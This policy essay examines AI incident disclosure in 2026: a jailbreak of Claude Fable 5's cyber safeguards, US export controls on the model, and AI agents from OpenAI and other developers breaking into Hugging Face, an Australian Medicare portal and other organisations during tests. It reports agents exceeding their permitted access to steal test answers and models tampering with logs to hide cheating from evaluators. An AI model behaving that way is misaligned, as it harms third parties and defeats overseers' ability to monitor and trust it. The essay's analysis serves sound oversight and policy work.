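On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. A week earlier Anthropic had written that, to its knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards strong and precise enough to release Mythos-level cyber capabilities generally. With Fable it gave up much of the precision, using classifiers that block many harmless cybersecurity questions to let fewer harmful ones through.

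At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone, including Americans, although the government had stated no objection to Americans using them.

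The letter gave no specific reasons. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. With the right prompt, the model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. At first the government gave Anthropic only verbal evidence of this.

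On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day, 19 days after the letter. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable. The president had disclaimed any system of approval four weeks before the release, but the disclaimer covered only his order's section on frontier models, and Commerce had acted under another law.

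Access remained restricted after the suspension ended. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a later version available only to organisations that pass the company's checks, at about a third of Mythos Preview's price per token. The lower price helps a small hospital's security team, but it also shows how quickly such capabilities can become affordable to others.

### How serious was the bypass?

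In its defence, Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also reported that every model it tested, even the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. If so, Amazon's discovery had provided no uplift, since an attacker could have got the same help from other models.

The comparison is useful but limited. The company described the flaws as minor and already known, so weaker models might be expected to find them. The test shows that the bypass had not yet produced anything beyond the reach of weaker models, but it does not show what the bypass would have produced against a harder target. An official who learned of a working bypass three days after the launch had some reason to ask about harder targets, but less reason to withdraw the product before getting an answer.

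Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but interrupted ordinary programming work more often. The company also reported that government researchers at CAISI had tested the new safeguards and the old ones, which had prompted the suspension, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic is the only source for that assessment.

Part of the difficulty was that there was no agreed way to rate the severity of a bypass, or "jailbreak". Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores how much capability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it assists, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. The draft that Anthropic published has no formula for combining these scores, and the choice of formula could change the rating. The Amazon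 technique, for example, would score low on added capability and probably low on breadth. But Anthropic had described it as essentially asking the model to read a body of code and fix any flaws, which sounds easy both to discover and to use. Adding the four scores might rate the technique as moderately serious, while multiplying them would rate it as trivial because the near-zero capability gain would cancel the rest.

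### Is access to a model an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence to export something it could previously export without one. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security, a law and policy publication, notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

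American law also treats handing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The rule would probably cover a foreign engineer who worked directly with a model's weights. It is much less clear that it covers a foreign customer, who only sends and receives text and never sees the weights.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the government's position strained. Regulators had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and had decided that technology is not released merely because someone could access it. The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, also cited a rule on military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but it applied to foreigners from every country. The government's best reply concerns distillation, which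 means training one model on another's answers to many questions. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But people can also reverse-engineer the compiled code of an ordinary program, and the rules on deemed exports explicitly exclude compiled code.

Lawfare was more sympathetic and found at least a plausible legal framework for the letter. The dispute reached court on 23 June, when the company Legion Legaltech sued. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, before a court had time to decide whether the department could use the same tool on the next model.

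Whether or not they are legal, export controls suit AI poorly. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, observes that such controls have historically worked far worse for software and data than for physical goods. Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips to one country and let others through, but Anthropic could not separate its customers that way, and a determined foreign intelligence service could use an American's account. The controls also kept foreign companies, including any on the Glasswing list, from using the models to repair their own systems.

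### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic was already in conflict with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. That dispute preceded the president's February order against the company's products, and it also led the Pentagon to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The label limited the use of its products by military agencies and defence contractors (Fortune, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rejected Anthropic's petition against the label in early June, when a federal court case was still open. The two sides negotiated privately and these details come from press accounts, so it is hard to judge how far apart their wording was. Lawfare considered the label legally dubious, unlike the export letter.

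No public evidence shows that the dispute caused the suspension. But the NSA is part of the Pentagon, so the official who decides whether Anthropic's models are dangerous works for a department that had called the company a danger to national security. Even if the NSA's tests are fair, Anthropic and its customers have reason to want evidence of that.

### Does compulsion deter sharing or make it reliable?

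The suspension intensified a disagreement about how governments should get information from companies. One view is that companies will stop reporting problems if the government punishes them for doing so, while the other is that they will share only what suits them unless the law requires more.

A simplified calculation shows when the first view holds. Suppose a company discovers a serious bypass in its own model. If it reports the bypass, the government suspends the model with probability *r*. If it keeps quiet, someone else finds and reports the bypass with probability *q*, and the government then suspends the model with probability *s*. If a suspension costs the company the same either way, reporting is the cheaper choice only when:

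*r* < *q* × *s*

With a 50% chance of discovery and an 80% chance of suspension after it, a company would gain from reporting only if the risk of suspension after reporting were below 40%. If the government treats companies that report the same as those it finds out, so that *r* equals *s*, silence always carries a lower risk of suspension unless discovery is certain. The calculation leaves out conscience, reputation and the damage an attack might do, all of which favour reporting. Patell and Guest make a similar point about signals between states, where a penalty works best if it falls only on those who break their word.

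Anthropic was penalized in June after an outsider's discovery, although it had not hidden anything. It had spent about ten weeks working with officials on the approach in the executive order, and the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Other companies could reasonably conclude that cooperating before a release gives little protection afterwards. They might also notice that a report about a rival's model can lead to its removal from the market, although there is no evidence that Amazon had this in mind.

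Anthropic's commitments of 30 June are weak evidence against the fear that companies will be deterred from reporting weaknesses in their models. The company promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, advance copies of its reports on misuse, and computing power for government tests. It also undertook to join the clearinghouse. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce dropped the licence requirement after the company agreed to a set of security commitments. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had also filed for a stock-market listing weeks earlier, with a valuation above $900 billion. It therefore had strong reasons to promise a great deal to get its best product back. The promises do not show whether it will later report every embarrassing weakness, and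 outsiders cannot count the ones it leaves out.

The White House treated OpenAI less severely, asking it to limit its forthcoming GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. Again, no law required the company to agree. Gold quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path in the June order. S&P Global (2026) reports that he was answering Ami Bera, a Democratic member who doubted that the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler also confirmed that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through interagency review, because the rules for such letters do not require it. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained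 that private letters were replacing rules that apply equally to everyone.

Kessler's answer partly supports the case for compulsion, since a framework that worked on goodwill alone would not need such a reminder. But the June letter was a poor example of compulsion, because it stopped people from using a model without requiring Anthropic or anyone else to disclose anything. A legal duty to report specified weaknesses, with a penalty for concealment and some protection for those who report promptly, would deter concealment without discouraging disclosure. O'Brien and colleagues had recommended much of this in 2024. Anthropic also asked for a power to block unsafe releases under a transparent statutory process. It has a commercial interest in rules that would also bind its competitors, but the request suggests that unpredictability bothered it more than compulsion did.

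### Secret thresholds

Such a duty would need a definition of what companies must report, but the government has classified the definition it uses for cyber capabilities. There are sound reasons for some of this secrecy. Test tasks may contain unpatched vulnerabilities. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to do badly on them and escape designation, and foreign spies could use a public list of covered models to identify the weights most worth stealing.

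These reasons for secrecy are stronger for the tasks than for the threshold or the result. Publishing a task may well make it useless as a test. A general description of the threshold, such as the ability to take over a defended company network without human help, would help an adversary much less. UK AISI's announcement that Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack did not give readers the means to repeat it. There is also less reason to hide a designation once a model is on sale and its developer has described its abilities in a system card.

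Secrecy prevents outsiders from detecting errors or favouritism. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the NSA designates any model that succeeds in at least half of its attempts at a task. A model with a true success rate of 40% would reach that threshold about 37% of the time in a test of ten attempts, but less than 3% of the time in a test of 100. The public does not know how many attempts the NSA's tests include. It also could not tell if officials lowered the threshold for a company they disliked, or raised it for one whose product they wanted released quickly.

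A time limit on secrecy would partly address both concerns. O’Brien and colleagues want to keep a capability quiet while defenders prepare, but this helps only while attackers don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. Once competitors have caught up, perhaps within the six to twelve months that Anthropic expected, secrecy offers little protection. The US government could then publish which models it had designated and why, and rival states could compare its judgement of a past danger with their own tests.

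### The cryptography findings

On 2 December 2026, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director disclosed in a joint statement that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The agencies added that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Officials and companies repeated this assessment at a meeting the next day, according to Reuters.

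The NSA nevertheless urged operators of the most sensitive military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The two messages are compatible, because an adversary can copy encrypted files today and read them once an attack becomes practical. If a secret must last *x* years, replacing the encryption takes *y* years, and an attack becomes practical in *z* years, some secrets could be read too early if *x* + *y* is greater than *z*. An agency with 15-year secrets and a five-year replacement programme needs its present encryption to hold for 20 years. A discovery that shortens *z* from 25 years to 15 poses no immediate threat to its messages, but the agency could no longer replace its encryption soon enough to protect all its secrets for the full 15 years.

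It remains unknown which methods the companies had weakened, or by how much. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, quotes a US official who said the discovery was different from a highly theoretical one that Anthropic had published earlier that week. The official would not name the companies. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography developer, said that such a statement from the NSA was "not business as usual".

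The companies came forward within six months of the suspension, so it had not ended private disclosure. They also had less to fear from reporting a weakness in widely used encryption, which is a fault in other people's systems, than from reporting a jailbreak, which is a fault in their own product and gives the government an obvious reason to withdraw a model. The reports do not indicate whether the companies used the clearinghouse or contacted officials they knew.

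Banks and ministries abroad have to decide how far to trust the NSA's reassurance. Many use the same encryption as American ones, and the NSA's job includes reading foreign communications. The agency could make its statement more credible by naming the affected methods once its own networks are safe, and by giving foreign governments enough detail to check the mathematics.

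## The agent intrusions of 2026: who told whom, and when

The agent intrusions of 2026 were more embarrassing for AI companies to report than weak encryption, because the companies' own agents had broken into outside organisations' computers during training and testing. No person had ordered the break-ins, and the victims could not tell from the intrusion alone who was responsible. The cases therefore show how quickly a developer finds such an incident and whether the developer's warning reaches people who can act on it.

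### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with some safeguards switched off. The agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to odd activity in its research systems. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
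| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline. Cyber tests resume two days later. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack and says it has told law enforcement. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected. |
| 19 July | A further alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents. |
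| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible. |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly. |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and outside researchers publish theirs. |

Hugging Face, the victim, detected the attack before the developer of the attacking model did. It used AI to sort its security alerts and then reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading commercial models for this work, but their safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack code. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers. On 16 July it still did not know which model had attacked it, so the law enforcement agencies it contacted had a report of an intrusion but no suspect.

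OpenAI linked its agents to the attack a week after it ended, partly by luck. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had stolen them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment when OpenAI learned that it was to blame. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The companies had been in contact since 17 July, but at that point OpenAI was asking only as a worried customer.

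The attack therefore went unattributed for at least four days after it became public. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) thinks it would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. That seems likely if the victim had been a government. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's detailed account of the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. He had time to draw that conclusion from the logs, but a ministry under attack might have to judge the intruder's intent on the first day.

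OpenAI's early account was incomplete. Its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026), said its security team had discovered the activity internally, which was true of the alert on 19 July. The statement omitted the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, which appeared in the technical report five weeks later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed or failed to act on these and other signs. First notices often need correcting, and Dubach reasonably argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that dated corrections are not a failure of public reporting, though silent changes would be. But another developer that read only the July statement would not have learned which early signs to look for.

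The outside review did not fill this gap. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and the AI safety group Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, without payment. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), their report, concentrates on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. It leaves out OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes, at OpenAI's request according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Outsiders have checked much of what the agents did, but the public still relies mainly on OpenAI for what its staff knew and when. The White House accord on outside auditors came a month later.

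### The Medicare portal

An earlier intrusion, in Australia, took far longer to come to light. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence from almost 100 pages of messages that a minister released to parliament on 23 November. The dates below are in Australian time; in US time, the access took place on 18 June.

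| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally. |
| 10 September | At 2.42 a.m. OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. |
| 11 September | The agency's security team finds the email in a daily check. |
| 15 September | The team confirms the flaw, tells Australia's signals intelligence agency and takes the portal offline. |
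| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learn of the breach. |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing. |
| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations from a rapid review. |

The email arrived 83 days after the access by the Australian calendar, or 84 counting from the American date of the access. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it, and Services Australia took five more to close the portal. For about a month, OpenAI knew of a security flaw in a foreign government's server that the server's owner did not know about. OpenAI found no sign that its agent had reached patient records, but anyone else who found the flaw during that time could have used it to get in.

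OpenAI found the breach because it had begun to search old training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack. Australia's warning therefore depended on good detection at Hugging Face, an unrelated private company. Services Australia had not noticed the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the hearing in Sydney that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

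Kwon gave two reasons for the month's delay after the discovery. OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Its staff had also seen the breach as a technical matter for technical counterparts, KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports, so they wrote to an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. An ordinary security researcher would have done the same, but OpenAI had access to ministers. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news story carried by Head Topics, says that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September, about a week before the government received formal notice. It is unclear whether Altman knew of the breach.

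The email outlined how the agent had made the server carry out instructions, listed what the agent had read and offered a briefing. The Australian side then added delays of its own. Nobody opened the message for almost 36 hours, a weekend followed, and officials rated the incident "low" in impact. Nobody brought in the country's AI Safety Institute until a minister's adviser texted the agency to ask whether it had done so, partly because "we will get asked when they were advised". A 2024 audit, covered by Information Age, had found the agency's arrangements for handling cyber incidents only "partly effective".

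Officials also worried about publicity. On 18 September, a staff member in the minister's office noticed that OpenAI had disclosed six other incidents overseas and asked whether it would publish this one too. The agency's head of cybersecurity said he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without mutual consent. Governments may have good reasons to ask for this, such as needing time to repair the system, but the request shows that the recipient of a warning can also have an interest in keeping it quiet.

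OpenAI says it now monitors training runs as they happen and notifies affected parties before it fully understands an incident. Kwon told the hearing that these changes had let the company warn the New South Wales government of another intrusion within 48 hours. One case is weak evidence, and OpenAI had a strong reason to be quick in the week before its hearing. But 48 hours is much shorter than 83 days, and most of the improvement probably comes from detecting the intrusion sooner.

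### Other developers and a shared contractor

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days of OpenAI's admission, and that Anthropic's dated back to April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the company blamed misconfigured evaluations and disclosed the breaches on 30 July. At least one of the three had therefore gone unpublicised for about three months. The Ukrainian news site bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* reports that a Google Gemini model also entered the systems of three companies during a cyber test in May.

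These accounts show that the problem extended beyond one company, but they give much less detail than the OpenAI reports about who first noticed each break-in or how long attribution took. The number of incidents each developer has admitted is a poor basis for ranking them, because companies that search their records more thoroughly will find more incidents.

Some developers also use the same security firm, Irregular, to run cyber evaluations. Dubach notes that OpenAI described incidents involving Irregular and UK AISI as separate from the Hugging Face attack. A contractor with several clients could give early warning, because it might see the same badly isolated test environment at two companies before either learned of the other's problem. It could also repeat one mistake with every client. Which happens depends largely on whether its contracts allow it to warn one client about a fault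 it found while working for another.

Governments learned of the intrusions in different ways. Australia and New South Wales heard from OpenAI. Law enforcement agencies first heard about the Hugging Face attack from the victim, because OpenAI had not yet connected itself to the attack. Mission Local reports that Reuters revealed another incident, in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents had acted in unintended ways.

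### Channels between companies

The companies already had a way to warn one another. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its member firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had signed an information-sharing agreement. It covers vulnerabilities in AI systems, threats to them, and capabilities that could endanger public safety or national security. The firms can share this information privately before they are willing to publish it.

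OpenAI could have used the agreement after its alerts of 27 June and 5 July. A note telling the other members that agents had taken over a shared service in a supposedly closed test might have prompted Anthropic, Google and Meta to check their own logs several weeks earlier. The public record doesn't show whether anyone sent one. The agreement would not have helped the victims directly, because neither Hugging Face nor Services Australia was a party to it, and it didn't require members to tell governments.

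An information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, shares information with more organisations. US industries such as banking and electricity have run ISACs since the late 1990s. A member that is attacked sends in technical details, such as the addresses the attacker used, and the centre's analysts remove identifying information and pass the rest to other members and often to government. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an ISAC for AI. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, recommends that it include AI companies as well as the organisations that might be attacked.

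The Hugging Face case is a good argument for that recommendation. If both companies had belonged to such a centre, Hugging Face could have sent it the server name and outside account found in its investigation, and an analyst could have asked OpenAI about them, perhaps before 20 July. This would have required Hugging Face to share those details early and OpenAI's staff to recognise them, but it would not have depended on OpenAI asking Hugging Face to cancel credentials that it had already cancelled.

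Security professionals did some of this work without an official centre. Hundreds of corporate security chiefs had reviewed the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) by 27 July. It gave defenders practical guidance a month before OpenAI's full report, though it had to rely on what the two companies had chosen to publish.

### Deadlines that would not have applied

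California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. If there is an imminent threat, the developer has 24 hours, according to an analysis by the California Assembly (2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets limits by type of harm, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

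The table applies the most relevant of these deadlines to the Medicare breach, as though each rule had covered it and every time limit had started on 12 August. It also includes the targets that OpenAI announced in September for publishing its own incidents.

| Rule | Time allowed | Last day to report | Actual email was late by |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | 15 August | 26 days |
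| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 17 August | 24 days |
| OpenAI's target, incident ready for disclosure | 6 business days | 20 August | 21 days |
| California SB 53 | 15 days | 27 August | 14 days |
| OpenAI's target, minor investigation needed | 12 business days | 28 August | 13 days |

Even the strictest of these deadlines would have cut only 26 days from the 88 between the break-in and the portal's closure. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns of the incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly gets more time to report. A deadline that ran from the break-in would be impossible to meet, since under SB 53 it would have expired on 4 July, more than a month before OpenAI knew about the break-in. Lawmakers who want earlier reports therefore have to require better monitoring too.

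Even if OpenAI had reported on time, its report would have gone to an emergency office in California, a state authority in New York or the European AI Office, not to the government that runs Medicare. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who study AI law, point out that the EU's AI Act allows confidential information to be shared with non-EU countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. They also criticise American state laws that restrict the sharing of some company reports. When the victim is in another country, the simplest rule would be to require the company to tell the affected system's owner and that country's national cyber agency directly.

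In practice none of these rules compelled a report. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. Three of their four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth applies only if a model deceives its developer to get round controls, does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and does so in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

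When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it was unclear whether the agents in the Hugging Face attack had tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI's August report said that models had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their logs to hide their cheating from the evaluator, which strengthened the case for concealment. It remained doubtful whether the attack met the last part of the definition, because nobody was hurt and the damage was limited. A deputy director of California's emergency office told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The Medicare breach was a weaker candidate, with less damage and no clear sign of deception.

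This definition delays the information officials need, because the developer must decide whether an incident reveals a catastrophic risk before the duty to report applies, and deciding that often takes an investigation. Arnold and Llerena would rather base reporting on whether an event is unexpected, involves advanced biological or cyber capabilities, or exposes a failure of security. Their tests would cover both intrusions, but also many minor ones. That is tolerable if a first notice takes an hour to write, but less so if every notice starts a full inquiry.

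SB 53 has one provision that applies to unreleased models before any harm occurs. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains that large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Such a summary might show that a company had become worried about its agents, but it would arrive too late and be too general to warn the owner of a vulnerable website.

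Australia may go further. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes Recommendation 3 of the country's rapid review, which is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and intrusions by agents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review set neither a rule nor a start date, although some headlines treated the recommendation as a new duty. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, with a regulator that can impose significant penalties.

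Australian law already requires a business that pays a ransom to hackers to report the payment within 72 hours, according to Mondaq's *Latest developments in AI, cyber security and digital platforms regulations*. But OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that it was up to them whether to disclose a break-in by their own agents.

### Why companies hold back, and the usual remedies

Legal liability is the most obvious deterrent to disclosure. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and compares the incident to the Morris worm, a self-spreading program that escaped its author's control in 1988. The comparison is imperfect because the law generally requires intentional access. Robert Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, and the courts convicted him although he had not meant to do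 so much damage. OpenAI did not intend its agents to enter Hugging Face. A civil claim for negligence would be easier to prove, and a detailed incident report would give the plaintiff useful evidence.

Australia is considering a "failure to prevent" offence, which would not require proof that anyone at the company intended the intrusion. As with the June suspension of Anthropic's models, the prospect of punishment could discourage companies from reporting. The government seems aware of this, since companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, according to Head Topics.

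Aviation offers the best-known remedy. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly survived. That airline warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines. In 1976 the United States set up a confidential reporting system, under which pilots and others send accounts of near misses to NASA rather than to the aviation regulator. NASA removes names before sharing the lessons. The regulator normally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot filed a report within ten days, but this protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

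People have since filed more than two million reports, which suggests that limited immunity and a trusted intermediary do encourage candour. It is harder to say how much the reports reduced crashes, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same years. The system would also need changes for AI. Removing a company's name from a report would conceal little, because only a handful of companies build frontier models, whereas there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers could combine and anonymise their reports. That would work better for counts of common failures than for an unusual incident that other companies could identify at once.

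The alerts OpenAI received before 11 July closely resemble aviation's near-miss reports. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed that AI companies systematically log such incidents and investigate the causes of the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. METR had documented dozens of further cases across the major companies.

Competition law is also an obstacle, more to sharing between companies than to reporting to a government. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on prices or output. A company that tells its rivals about a dangerous new capability also reveals how far its research has advanced, and if they all then delay a release, the delay could look like an agreement to limit supply. Companies had the same worry about sharing cybersecurity information. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that exchanging technical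 information about threats was unlikely to break antitrust law, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 added an explicit exemption and some protection from lawsuits.

Those protections only partly fit AI incidents. Congress had in mind information such as stolen credentials and software flaws, and probably not an explanation of how a training method led an agent to cheat, although that may be what another developer most needs to know. The protections also aren't permanent. Congress let the 2015 act lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and company lawyers had good reason to advise caution during that time.

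Confidentiality limits what an incident report can contain. Records of an agent's actions may include customers' prompts, other people's passwords, and unrepaired flaws. Hugging Face saw a benefit in doing its forensic work on its own computers, because no stolen credentials left the company. The usual solution is to report in stages. The first notice covers which system is affected, how the intruder got in and whom to call. The fuller account follows once the victim has repaired the flaw and lawyers have removed private data. Arnold and Llerena recommend this approach when a rapid full report would interfere with repairs. Kwon drew much the same lesson, saying it was better to inform people "even with partial information".

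They also suggest that many incidents, such as the one at Hugging Face, could be reported on more relaxed timelines. That may be sensible for a full report to a regulator, but it is poor advice for the first notice to a victim. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between detecting a flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. Even if ten hours is extreme, OpenAI's 29 days were far too long.

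Reputation is the hardest obstacle to remove by law, because the public will judge a company by what it admits. Lawmakers can at least separate the inquiry from the assignment of blame. Australia's Cyber Security Act (Australian Government, 2024) created a Cyber Incident Review Board, with provisions on its independence, legal privilege and whether courts may admit the information that organisations give it. A similar body for AI could have asked what OpenAI's staff understood on 27 June, which METR and Redwood agreed not to examine.

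### As disclosure becomes more expensive

Eight months before the Hugging Face attack, CNAS warned that voluntary sharing would weaken as the burden on developers grew. A developer with few incidents to disclose can be open with little effort or risk. As its models become more capable, it has more incidents to find, more people to notify and more to lose from each announcement.

By October, OpenAI was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for past incidents. Each incident it found could lead to another apology, and California's attorney general had already opened an investigation. A competitor that searched less would save money and appear to have better-behaved models. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts without finding a comparable breach of an Australian government website, but outsiders cannot easily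 compare the two searches.

OpenAI nevertheless continued to disclose incidents, including one that the victim would probably never have found. This is evidence against the most pessimistic version of the CNAS argument, in which companies stop disclosing, but it is not very strong because OpenAI was by then under investigation and its competitors were disclosing too. The argument mainly concerns later cases, when fewer people are watching and a company finds an old intrusion that nobody else knows about.

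OpenAI itself has asked for stricter rules. Fortune reports that a month after the attack, the company publicly urged California to strengthen SB 53, and Kwon told the Australian hearing that mandatory disclosure would set "clear expectations". If the law required disclosure, a company would not have to argue internally over whether to report, and its competitors would have the same duty. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the broader bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, so its support may depend on how much a new law requires.

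Egan and colleagues want the White House's science office and CAISI to prepare a mandate in case the voluntary arrangements fail, but they do not recommend imposing it now. It would cover information-sharing and tests for dangerous capabilities. They also recommend protecting whistleblowers, rehearsing incidents with companies, and agreeing on best practices for incident response with other countries, including adversaries. Preparing early helps because a government that writes its reporting rules during a crisis may cover only what the latest incident seemed to require. But the plan needs to specify what would trigger the mandate, and officials who depend on voluntary reports may not learn that companies have stopped sending them.

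## The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement on how AI companies should check their own models. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that an executive order issued the same day requires federal agencies to use the term wherever the law allows.

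### One page, four layers

Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined similar White House commitments in 2023, did not sign.

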